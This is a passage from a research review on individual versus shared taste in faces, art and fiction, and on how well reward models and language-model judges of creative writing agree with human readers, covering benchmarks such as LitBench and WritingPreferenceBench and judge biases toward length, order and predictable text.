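which is the correlation to expect with the average of another panel of the same size. With r at 0.2, ten readers give 0.71 and fifty give 0.93. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that psychologists had misread such figures as proof that people share a taste in faces. Eighty judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 would reach a reliability of 0.90. A developer who wants a stable pooled score can be reassured by a high reliability, but it doesn't show that an individual reader will like what the panel likes.

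### Creativity as agreement among judges

In the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982, a product is creative to the extent that observers familiar with the field independently agree that it is. *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012) points out that this removes the need for explicit criteria, since judges may agree that a work is creative without knowing why. *A scattered CAT*, a critical review by Cseh and Jeffries, notes that researchers often treat the technique as a gold standard.

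The definition makes the experts' agreement the ground truth, so a great deal depends on who counts as a suitable judge. Amabile had artists, art teachers and psychologists rate collages by 22 girls aged 7 to 11. The artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' but only at 0.44 with the psychologists'.

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether ordinary readers could replace experts. In the study, 205 college students each had ten minutes to write a "SciFaiku", a three-line science-fiction poem. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6, without discussing them or explaining their ratings. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.21.

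The students' average rating had a reliability of 0.94, higher than the poets' 0.83, but only because there were so many students. With ten raters in each group, the reliabilities would be 0.58 for students and 0.80 for poets. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.12 between two students' ratings and about 0.3 between two poets' ratings.

Noise can't explain the gap between the groups. Given how reliable both averages were, two panels with identical taste would have correlated at about 0.88. So the students shared a taste of their own, and it had little to do with the poets'. The students also agreed with each other less than the poets did, but nobody rated the poems twice, so it isn't clear how much of their disagreement was personal taste rather than noise.

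Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that experts can agree and still apply the wrong standards. The poets had all answered a notice on a website for alumni of one poetry workshop, so Bourdieu's suspicion that shared training produces agreement applies to them too. The finding that poets marked more harshly than students, averaging 3.09 against 4.47, is doubtful. The students' averages for some poems are as high as 6.88 on a scale that ended at 6, so there is an error in their scores. If the error only stretched or shifted the scale, it wouldn't affect the correlation.

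Some experience of writing, short of a professional career, may be enough to judge it well. In an earlier study, gifted high-school writers rated stories and poems. They agreed acceptably with each other, and their ratings correlated strongly with those of experts. Kaufman and Baer (2012) reviewed such comparisons in *Beyond New and Appropriate* and concluded that novices may be poor judges but that "quasi-experts", who have some experience of a field, may be a workable compromise.

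Later research on stories also suggests that experts and other readers value different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) uses five earlier sets of judgments on human and AI stories. It models each reader's preferences separately from measurable features of the text, then groups readers by the features that mattered most to them. One group, mostly non-experts, put more weight on how readable and rich the text was, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed and how the emotional tone changed.

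In *Warm, lively, rough?*, people rated the aesthetic effects of artworks, such as whether they seemed warm or cold, and those who knew more about art agreed with each other no more than those who knew less. This doesn't contradict the result for poems, because the raters were describing effects rather than judging quality. But it suggests that training may teach people to rank works alike without making them experience the works alike.

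### Why people agree more about faces than about art

Hönekopp estimated the personal share of taste in faces by having people rate the same photographs twice, a week apart. In three experiments, personal liking made up 49%, 56% and 44% of stable taste. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same method with 95 women, who rated 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks. The table gives each component's share of the variance in Hönekopp's first experiment and among the participants whom Leder and colleagues told to follow their own taste.

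| Images | General appeal | Personal liking | Leniency | Noise | Personal share of stable taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Hönekopp | 34% | 33% | 13% | 18% | 49% |
| Faces, Leder and colleagues | 45% | 26% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| Abstract art, Leder and colleagues | 16% | 47% | 13% | 23% | 74% |

The last column leaves out leniency, which may reflect how people use the scale or real differences in how much they like things. Hönekopp found that judges who gave higher ratings also tended to look at the faces for longer, which suggests that leniency is partly a real difference in liking. Counting leniency as taste raises his personal shares to between 57% and 65%. Preference pairs avoid the question because a reader's leniency applies to both stories.

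Leder and colleagues told the other half of their participants to rate what people in general would like. The personal share for abstract art fell only from 74% to 68%, so participants disagreed about other people's taste almost as much as their own tastes differed. A developer who asks paid readers to choose on behalf of the public may get much the same disagreement as one who asks them what they like themselves.

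Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, compared five kinds of images. People mostly shared a taste in faces and landscapes, but differed strongly over artworks and the interiors and exteriors of buildings. In a second experiment, the same participants rated both landscapes and building exteriors. They agreed more about the landscapes, though their ratings were equally reliable for both, so inconsistent ratings don't explain the difference.

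A later paper on films, *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, gives comparable figures for still images, based on how closely each person's ratings follow the average of everyone else's. The scores are 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. The press release on Vessel's study, the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), overstates the disagreement when it claims that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite, since a score of 0.31 still means that people tend to like what others like.

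Vessel suggests that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because judging these matters more in daily life, but the experiments didn't test this. If he is right, personal taste should matter a great deal in fiction, which is as much a product of culture as painting is. But stories contain people and events, and Leder and colleagues cite evidence that viewers agree more about paintings of recognisable things than about abstract ones. None of these studies used stories, so the personal share for fiction could be well below 74%.

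The personal share also depends on which works people compare. When Hönekopp reanalysed his data using only the faces with middling average ratings, the personal share rose to 84%, and when he used only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 35%. The amount of personal liking hardly changed, but general appeal varied about ten times as much among the extreme faces. Hume's examples fit this pattern, since readers agree that Milton is better than Ogilby but differ over Ovid and Horace. Two stories by the same model for the same request are often about equally competent, so a reader's choice between them may reflect mostly personal liking and noise. If so, preference pairs would contain less information about general appeal as models improve and write fewer plainly bad stories.

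### Predicting one reader's choices

Researchers can also look for personal taste by trying to predict a reader's choices. If a model fitted to her past choices predicts her choices between new texts better than any model of the general public could, she must have a stable taste of her own. This method tends to underestimate personal taste because it misses any liking for one text that doesn't carry over to others.

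Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected data for such models in *LiteraryTaste*. They paid each of 60 freelancers $100 to answer a survey about their reading and choose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old and modern fiction, poetry, an online writing forum and a workshop for expert writers. In 600 of the 2,000 pairs, a language model wrote one of the passages. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.14.

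For each person, the researchers trained a small reward model on 90 of that person's pairs and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until they had tested every pair. On average, the models predicted 75.8% of choices correctly, and about 70% when trained on only 15 pairs. A model trained on majority votes correctly predicted 67.7% of them. A general language model did about as well without seeing any of the data.

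The two kinds of model had to predict different things, so the difference of eight percentage points doesn't measure the gain from personalisation. A fair test would have both predict the same reader's choices. The kappa gives a rough limit on how well a pooled model could do. If a share 0.5 + d of readers prefers one text, two random readers choose alike with probability 0.5 + 2d². A kappa of 0.14 means that they choose alike about 57% of the time, so d is typically about 0.19. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would then match an individual reader at most 69% of the time. This estimate ignores the readers' "unsure" answers, but it suggests that 75.8% would be a gain of at least seven points from personalisation.

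However, the testing method may have inflated that figure. The researchers trained each personal model for ten passes through the data, tested it after every pass, and reported the best result. If they chose the best pass separately for each set of ten test pairs, even a model that guessed at random after every pass would average about 74%. Successive passes of a real model give similar results, so the inflation should be smaller, but it could still account for much of the gain. The majority-vote model's score would be inflated much less because each of its tests had about 200 pairs. The data suggest that readers have personal tastes in short passages, but the size of the gain will remain uncertain until someone repeats the test and chooses the pass on separate data.

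Chung and colleagues found that readers' survey answers about what they like were of only limited use in predicting their choices. General language models given five of a reader's past choices predicted the reader's other choices correctly only about 55% of the time.

Two papers use personal taste to train or adapt models that write stories. *StoryLens* (2026) draws preference profiles from real readers' reviews, trains a model to score how well a rewritten passage fits a profile, and uses that score as the reward for a second model that does the rewriting. Reviews describe reactions to books people have read, so they may predict taste better than survey answers do, but errors in the profile carry over into the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses language models that play the role of readers, such as a literary magazine's fiction editor who values restraint and penalizes clichés.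 Tests with simulated readers can show whether a method learns a consistent taste, but not whether real readers' tastes are consistent.

### How many ratings a personal model needs

Researchers have better data on personal taste in images, because several datasets record who gave each rating. PARA has 31,220 photographs, each rated by about 25 of its 438 raters, and LAPIS has 11,723 artworks, each rated by about 24 of 567. REAL-CUR contains photographs from people's own albums, and *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) reports about 200 per person. Only the owner rates each picture, so the data can't separate a picture's general appeal from the owner's liking for it. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) has more than 200 ratings per person in each of three kinds of image, so researchers can test whether a model of someone's taste learned from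 one kind works on another.

A model can appear to have learned a user's taste when it has only learned how generously that user rates. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) points out that adding a fixed number to every prediction for a user can improve the results when researchers pool everyone's ratings. It therefore measures how well a model ranks images for each user separately.

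In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) use the same kind of measure to show how much a person's own ratings add. They run each image through existing models that can process pictures to get several hundred numbers describing it. From many other people's ratings, they estimate the average weight people give each number and how those weights vary between people. A new user starts with the average weights, and her ratings then move them towards her own taste, mostly in the ways that other people's weights vary.

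In the simplest case, with one feature, n ratings move the estimate a fraction

n / (n + σ²/v)

of the way from the average weight to the one that fits her ratings best. Here σ² is the noise in her ratings and v is how much people's weights vary. If the noise is ten times the variation, ten ratings move the estimate halfway and 100 move it 91% of the way.

The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, averaged over people. The middle column covers the 50 raters of photographs who agreed least with everyone else.

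| Ratings from the person | Photographs | Photographs, least typical raters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 0.640 | 0.457 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| 100 | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.627 |

For photographs, even 100 ratings improved only slightly on the pooled model. For artworks, ten ratings added 0.11 and 100 added 0.21, which fits the evidence on taste in art. A model fitted to only ten of a person's ratings, with no information about other people, reached 0.325 for photographs and 0.265 for artworks, well below the pooled model. So a personal model with few ratings needs to learn from a crowd first. Networks trained directly on PARA's photographs score higher on PARA's original test, though Jadhav and colleagues think this comes mainly from a better pooled model. They didn't test more than 100 ratings per person.

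These numbers may not hold for fiction. Rating 100 pictures is quick, but Chung's readers took two to five hours to complete the survey and compare 100 pairs of very short passages. To learn how tastes vary, a developer would also need many other readers of similar texts, and 60 may be too few. Jadhav and colleagues warn that their method works least well for users who are unlike any of the people it learned from.

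### Would a personal model narrow a reader's taste?

A model fitted to a reader's past choices gives its highest scores to stories like the ones she chose. If she has always preferred stories like B, which explains what the phone call meant, she will keep getting explanations. She will then be choosing between stories the model expected her to like, so her choices will seem to confirm that she wants nothing else. By Levinson's argument, she would lose the chance to find greater rewards in works she doesn't yet appreciate.

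Some evidence suggests that experience shapes taste, which makes this worry more serious. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports that even identical twins in one study differed over which faces were attractive, mostly because of experiences unique to each person. If the same holds for fiction, the stories a model writes for a reader now will affect what she likes later.

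One reply is that a pooled model doesn't widen anyone's taste either, since it gives nearly every reader story C. A personal score only predicts what a reader would like, and a developer can decide how to use it. The calculation in *Undertone* can estimate how uncertain each prediction is, so a developer could sometimes offer a story with an uncertain prediction. A reader may also want to be surprised. Chung's survey asked how important it was that a text surprised or challenged the reader, and repetition wouldn't satisfy someone who values this.

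Tastes also have many parts. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* describes people taking pleasure in a work's form, in the artist's skill, and in the emotions and thoughts it prompts. A story can be familiar in one of these and new in another. A reader who chose B for the daughter could get another story about a daughter, but with an unexplained ending. A developer who knows what that reader liked about B can choose such a story more deliberately than one who knows only the average reader's taste.

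This shows that a personal model can widen taste, but training on immediate choices does not reward it for doing so. If a reader dislikes her first unexplained ending but would enjoy her fifth, the signal records only the dislike. A developer would have to ask her again after months of reading and reward the model for stories that she came to like. Hönekopp, and Leder and colleagues, left only a week between ratings, so their figures count any taste that lasts a week as stable, even one that a year of different reading would change.

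## Testing automated judges of writing against human verdicts

Asking readers again after months of reading is slow and expensive, and many developers can't afford enough human choices even once, so they use reward models or model judges instead. To test either kind of judge, researchers set aside pairs of texts that people have already chosen between. They show the judge the pairs without the choices and count how often it picks the same text as the people did, which random guessing would do half the time.

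Many judges favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders. In *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, 2,480 story comparisons produced 4,960 verdicts. The best possible score varies between tests. It was about 69% for a pooled model predicting one of Chung's readers, and it is higher against a majority verdict, which is easier to predict than one person's choice.

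A high match rate can also overstate agreement. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human verdicts on the chatbot test MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.51. The match rate leaves out ties, which may explain part of the gap.

### Fourteen tests for a short story

Early model judges of fiction did no better than chance. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) asked eight people with backgrounds in creative writing how they would measure the creativity of a short story, and turned their answers into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the writer makes the fictional world believable to the senses. The researchers then reduced 12 stories from *The New Yorker* to one-sentence plots and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 write stories of similar length from those plots. Ten other experts, including literary agents and professors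 of creative writing, applied the tests to all the stories without knowing who had written each one.

The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. Three experts judged each story. Their agreement on individual tests averaged a kappa of 0.41, and their counts of the tests each story passed correlated at 0.69. Part of that correlation is probably due to the large gap between the magazine's stories and the models', since people agree more easily about works that differ greatly, as Hönekopp found with faces.

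The researchers then had the three models apply the same tests. Each model had to list the relevant details in the story before it answered yes or no. The models' average kappas against the majority verdict of the three experts were between −0.01 and 0.04. The highest kappa on any single test was 0.31, for GPT-4 on originality of thought. A working automated judge would have saved a lot of money, because an expert needed about half an hour and $20 for each story.

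The experts' verdicts are an imperfect standard. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their panel came mostly from literary fiction and that work from other traditions, such as plays that deliberately withhold a satisfying ending, may score lower on the tests. The models also had to expand their drafts repeatedly, up to 20 times, to match the length of the magazine stories, which may have made the drafts worse. All three models are now obsolete, so newer judges need to be tested separately.

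### LitBench and the votes of Reddit readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test built from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. It consists of pairs of stories that people wrote for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as preferred. The test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 or later, and a separate set of 43,827 older pairs is for training reward models.

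Votes depend on more than the story, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with close vote counts. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the winner appeared later than the loser. The winner was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

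These filters mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on about 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% on the test. Another, trained on more than a million pairs that followed the timing rule but were not balanced for length, reached 70% and still strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge without special training, matching 73% of the votes. Two small open models matched only 58% and 60%. Reward models trained on LitBench's own pairs reached 78%. One kind of reward model fell to 72% when it had to write out its reasons before choosing.

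Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what kinds of stories had won. The preferred stories often had a twist or a joke, such as a tyrant queen defeating her opponents with absurd politeness. The rejected ones tended to be dry or confusing, but few lost because of bad grammar.

### WritingPreferenceBench and trained annotators

Reward models usually train on data in which the worse answer often contains an error, so they may have learned to spot errors more than to recognise good writing. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to test models without such errors as a clue. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of answers, all written by language models. Two writing instructors drafted requests in 51 categories, and 20 models each wrote five answers to every request. An automated screen then removed about 15% of the answers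 for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request.

Eleven annotators trained for eight hours on a shared rubric and scored the remaining texts from 0 (unusable) to 3 (publishable). A pair entered the test only if at least two of its three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The researchers also excluded pairs whose texts differed greatly in length.

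On this test, four standard reward models matched the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 general language models 53.9%. The best match was 81.8%, by a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality probably requires this kind of reasoning.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The 81.8% is one model's score on the English pairs, and the same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese ones. Two other reward models that reason before choosing scored between 50% and 63%, and the average for all three across both languages is about 64.6%. Among the general language models, those with explicit reasoning did no better than the others. On LitBench, writing out reasons made a reward model less accurate.

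The average of 52.7% also combines very different models. One standard reward model matched 62.6% of the English choices, far too many to be explained by guessing, and another was built for mathematics. Two of the four models have almost the same English score in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

Ying and colleagues also call the judges unstable across genres. One reward model matched only 18.2% of the human choices on Chinese poetry. But nearly every percentage reported for that genre is a multiple of one-eleventh, so the test probably had only 11 pairs, of which the model got two right. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time. With 21 models tested on several small genres, a few scores like this would turn up by chance.

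### Why the two tests disagree

The difference between 78% and 52.7% comes largely from the reward models tested. Those tested on LitBench had trained on tens of thousands of choices from the same forum, while those tested on WritingPreferenceBench had trained on other data and had to match the verdicts of an unfamiliar panel. General language models allow a fairer comparison, and the table shows how often the two tested on both benchmarks matched the human verdict.

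| Judge | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English | English fiction only | WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.0% | 56.6% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 52.0% |

Language can't be the main reason for the drop, because both models also did much worse on the English pairs. The mixture of genres doesn't explain it either. WritingPreferenceBench includes résumés, meeting minutes and product manuals, but neither model did better on English fiction than on the English pairs as a whole.

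The screen for errors probably explains some of it, since a judge that relies on mistakes has less to go on once they are removed. The length controls probably don't. LitBench balanced length exactly, but on WritingPreferenceBench the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that favored longer texts would have had an advantage there, and some of the 81.8% may come from this.

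Whether people or models wrote the texts seems to matter more. LitBench's stories are by people, while WritingPreferenceBench's are by models. In a further experiment, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their best reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. When 46 paid readers compared these stories, they chose the higher-scoring one 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge of the Reddit stories, did no better than chance on these pairs. *CLIN* (2026) describes a similar pattern with short Persian literary texts, where model judges agreed less with people about overall creativity and emotion when a model had written the text.

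The labels differ too. A Reddit vote count averages out more personal taste than three annotators' scores do, but the annotators scored against a rubric, while the Reddit readers only voted for what they enjoyed.

LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench also gave the judges different instructions. LitBench tested six prompts on 500 training pairs and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Three of the six asked the judge to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit. WritingPreferenceBench used the same prompt for every judge, asking about creativity, style and emotional effect. Some of the 73% on LitBench may therefore reflect knowledge of what Reddit users like, such as twist endings, rather than an ability to tell which story is better.

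No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. Having WritingPreferenceBench's annotators score LitBench's stories would help, because the texts would stay the same while the labels changed.

### Predictable prose and a judge's own prose

A judge that only guesses will score about 50%. On the 600 Chinese pairs, OpenAI's o3 scored 42%, too low for guesswork, so it must have responded to real differences between the texts and often preferred what the annotators disliked. Researchers have looked for such differences in how predictable a text is and in who wrote it.

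A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, and less probable tokens are more surprising. A text with low average surprise per token is predictable to the model and has high typicality. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used typicality to explain why judges might favour their own writing. They studied 33,000 chatbot conversations, each with two models' answers and a human verdict.

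Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference in eight models. When people had preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 as judge agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they had preferred the other answer, it agreed 42.5% of the time. The difference, 0.52, was the highest among the eight models, and they interpret it as a strong bias.

That interpretation is doubtful, because people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. A second person who picked GPT-4's answer at random 88% of the time would score 0.76. According to the published counts, GPT-4 picked its own answer in 90% of the pairs, hardly more often than people did.

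Wataoka and colleagues have stronger evidence on typicality. They compared how often people and six open models preferred the more predictable of two answers. Most of the models favoured it more strongly than people did, and for most models it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. A follow-up with newer Llama models gave similar results. Judges may therefore favour their own writing mainly because they find it predictable. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that a judge's post-training data and the style of the answers also affect self-preference. However, Wataoka and colleagues couldn't measure typicality for GPT-4, and their texts were chatbot answers, not fiction.

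*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a model judge with human readers on 200 stories, 100 by people from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by five language models. The readers and the judge rated each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written it. The readers rated the two sets about equally for creativity, 3.16 for human stories and 3.27 for AI ones, and their ratings differed reliably on only two of the 11 qualities. The judge gave the AI stories higher scores on all 11. On novelty, its averages were 4.90 for AI stories and 4.20 for human ones.

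The judge also ranked the human stories differently than readers did. The correlation between their rankings was 0.23 for creativity, 0.31 for how elaborate a story was, and 0.01 for surprise. Readers usually called creative stories original and surprising too, but the judge's creativity scores followed elaboration most closely. However, the judge's scores were so high that they left little room to rank the stories. Every AI story got 5 out of 5 for creativity, and the human stories averaged 4.90. Asking the judge to choose between two stories would have avoided this problem and might have produced closer agreement with readers.

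The readers gave slightly higher ratings to more predictable stories, so an automated judge that does the same is biased only if it raises its ratings for predictable text more than people do. Tutone and colleagues suggest that readers may find very unpredictable texts disjointed.

### Following two judges through training

Post-training may make a model's writing more predictable and also teach the model to reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, such a judge would give lower scores to a model that learned to write more originally. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of open models with 7 billion parameters each, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both families have public copies saved after pretraining, then after training to imitate example answers, and then after DPO. OLMo-2 also has a copy saved after a final stage of reinforcement learning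 on tasks with checkable answers.

Each of the seven copies wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made". The stories became more predictable with training. Surprise per token, measured with a pretrained model from the other family, was 7% to 9% lower for stories from OLMo-2's trained stages than for those from its pretrained stage, and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr's.

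Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. A pretrained model can't follow instructions, so the researchers didn't ask for a verdict. They showed it both stories, followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response", and recorded how probable A and B were as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders and repeated everything with "better" in place of "creative". For each judge, they then fitted

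p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length),

where p is the probability of choosing the first story. A negative b means that the judge prefers more predictable stories of the same length.

Post-training did not make b clearly more negative, as it would have if it had taught the judges to prefer predictable writing. Under "better", OLMo-2's b fell only from −0.057 to −0.069, and Zephyr's rose from +0.024 to +0.076. At the best estimate, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

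The effects of story length and display order changed more. When asked which story was more creative, both model families became more likely to choose the longer one. When asked which was better, Zephyr leaned further towards longer stories and OLMo-2 further towards shorter ones. Display order also mattered more by the end of training. On the creativity question, the average gap between a judge's answers to the same pair shown in each order rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr.

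The researchers also checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. The table shows how often it did, over 60 pairs.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretrained | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after imitation | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, pretrained | 88% | 97% |
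| Zephyr, after imitation | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

When the criterion was "creative", the trained OLMo-2 judges mostly answered A, whichever text was in that position. Zephyr, after imitation training, confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning unusual. If creativity requires both novelty and value, that judge was scoring only novelty. A rubric that asks a judge to reward creativity could have the same problem, and a developer can check by scrambling a few stories and seeing whether the judge prefers them.

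The study is small, and the judges had 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The models stopped writing after 220 tokens, which left some stories unfinished. The "better" question was accidentally ungrammatical, though two judges still passed the scrambled-text check when it was repeated with correct wording. More importantly, each pair contained stories from different stages of training, so a judge that seemed to prefer more predictable stories might have preferred writing from a later stage.

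Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to remove that problem by comparing pairs of stories from Zephyr's final stage that differed mainly in predictability. Sampling more randomly made the stories less predictable but sometimes incoherent. In one, a character says that a river hasn't existed for centuries and then asks why it is missing from a map. The researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. An automated judge with the same preference might only be favoring coherent stories. Testing whether it favors originality would require stories that are both surprising and coherent, perhaps by human writers.

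The study also measured only how post-training changes a judge. A judge could already favour predictable text after pretraining, as OLMo-2 did slightly, so the result is compatible with Wataoka's.

### Labels, close calls and selection

A match rate doesn't measure whether the human choices are worth matching. A reward model that reaches 78% on LitBench has learned a lot about what voters on one forum prefer, and Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Their votes may not measure quality at all. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench agreed partly because they had trained on the same rubric, so Bourdieu's doubt about shared training applies to them as well. Researchers who reuse the labels may inherit any weakness in them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for instance, reuses 263 of the pairs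 and describes them as matched for length.

Some labels assume that human writing is better than AI writing, which is disputed. *StoryAlign* (2026) finds that existing reward models struggle to predict people's preferences between stories, and offers a new one. Some of the new model's training pairs consist of a human story and a language model's rewrite of it, with the original automatically labelled as better. The researchers checked this assumption on only 20 samples. General readers in Chakrabarty's study of imitations leaned towards the AI passages, so a judge trained this way might disagree with them even if it matched its own labels perfectly.

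LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench leave out close calls by dropping pairs that had similar vote counts or that annotators couldn't agree on. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many of the choices where taste matters most. Training pairs are often close calls, so a judge will probably agree with people less often in training than on these benchmarks.

A match rate also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or biased. Two judges could each match 70% of human choices, one making random mistakes and the other overrating long stories. Only the second would teach a model to write longer stories if used as a reward. LitBench's length-biased reward model scored 70%, and the researchers found the bias only by separately checking which stories it chose.

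A match rate on ordinary writing also doesn't show how well a judge resists over-optimization. Having the judge pick its favorite of 64 stories, as Fein and colleagues did, is a mild version of training against it. Their reward model's success rate was 78% on Reddit stories but 57% in that experiment. Some of that drop comes from using individual readers' choices instead of vote totals, and some from the change to AI stories. A developer could measure the effect of selection by repeating the comparison with the judge's favorite of 4, 16 and 64 stories, to see whether readers' preference for its choice keeps growing or starts to shrink.

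## Training story writers on learned rewards and model judges

Picking the best of 64 finished stories leaves little room to exploit a judge's errors. Training changes the model to suit the judge's verdicts, so over many rounds it can learn to write whatever the judge overrates. Researchers have built rewards for fiction from writers' corrections, screenwriters' choices, a large model's rubric scores, and the text of published novels.

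### A reward learned from corrections

Both texts in a preference pair may be bad, so *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) starts from corrections. It uses 1,282 paragraphs of 150 to 400 words that language models wrote and trained writers edited, making about eight changes to each. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The edited version always counts as the better one. The two versions have nearly the same content and differ where a writer saw a fault.

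The researchers trained a small reward model on 1,000 of these paragraphs. It matched 74% of human choices on average across five collections of judgments, but the results varied widely. On one collection that paired human writing with AI writing, it was right 99.8% of the time, and the AI detector Pangram got 100% on the same pairs. On choices by ordinary chatbot users, the reward model got 51%. It seems to have learned partly to recognise AI prose, which helps only when the AI text is worse.

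To test whether the scores were useful, the researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. They trained both models to edit as the writers had, by listing weak phrases, rewriting each one and substituting the new versions. The editing model produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model scored them all. Nine professional writers, three for each set, ranked the first draft, a random revision and the top-scoring revision. On average, the top-scoring revision ranked 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Most of the improvement came from choosing the best-scoring revision, since a typical revision was only slightly better than the draft.

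Larger score differences predicted writers' preferences more reliably. A writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when the gap was more than three points. A developer could therefore train only on pairs that score far apart.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether their reward model could choose among 20 revisions of one draft, which is much easier than training a writing model on it, and they didn't try that. They also used the reward model to compare human and AI writing, after retraining it with 100 added paragraphs by prize-winning authors, each given a fixed score of 10, and 80 from literary magazines, each given a fixed score of 7.5. The retrained model gave prize-winning authors a median of 8.9, and language models with only a short prompt between 4.8 and 6.6. But published human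 prose had high scores in the training data and AI drafts had lower ones, so a reward model that had only learned to tell the two apart would produce much the same ranking.

### A judge that gives reasons

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained a judge that analyses two continuations of a story before choosing between them. They had professional screenwriters choose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. The screenwriters didn't explain their choices, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the explanations. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. This left about 1,400 examples for the judge to imitate.

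The judge was then trained with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others where several large models had agreed. It received a reward of +1 for picking the labelled choice and −1 for picking the other. The trained judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 60.0% for Gemini itself.

It isn't clear how much the screenwriters' taste shaped the judge's decisions. Gemini wrote the explanations, and the screenwriters may have had other reasons. The paper's appendix also describes the preference data as machine annotations chosen by consensus, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's account of 4,000 human labels.

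To train the writer, Li and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several stories for the same request. The training program compares each story's reward with the others:

push = (story's reward − group average) / group's standard deviation.

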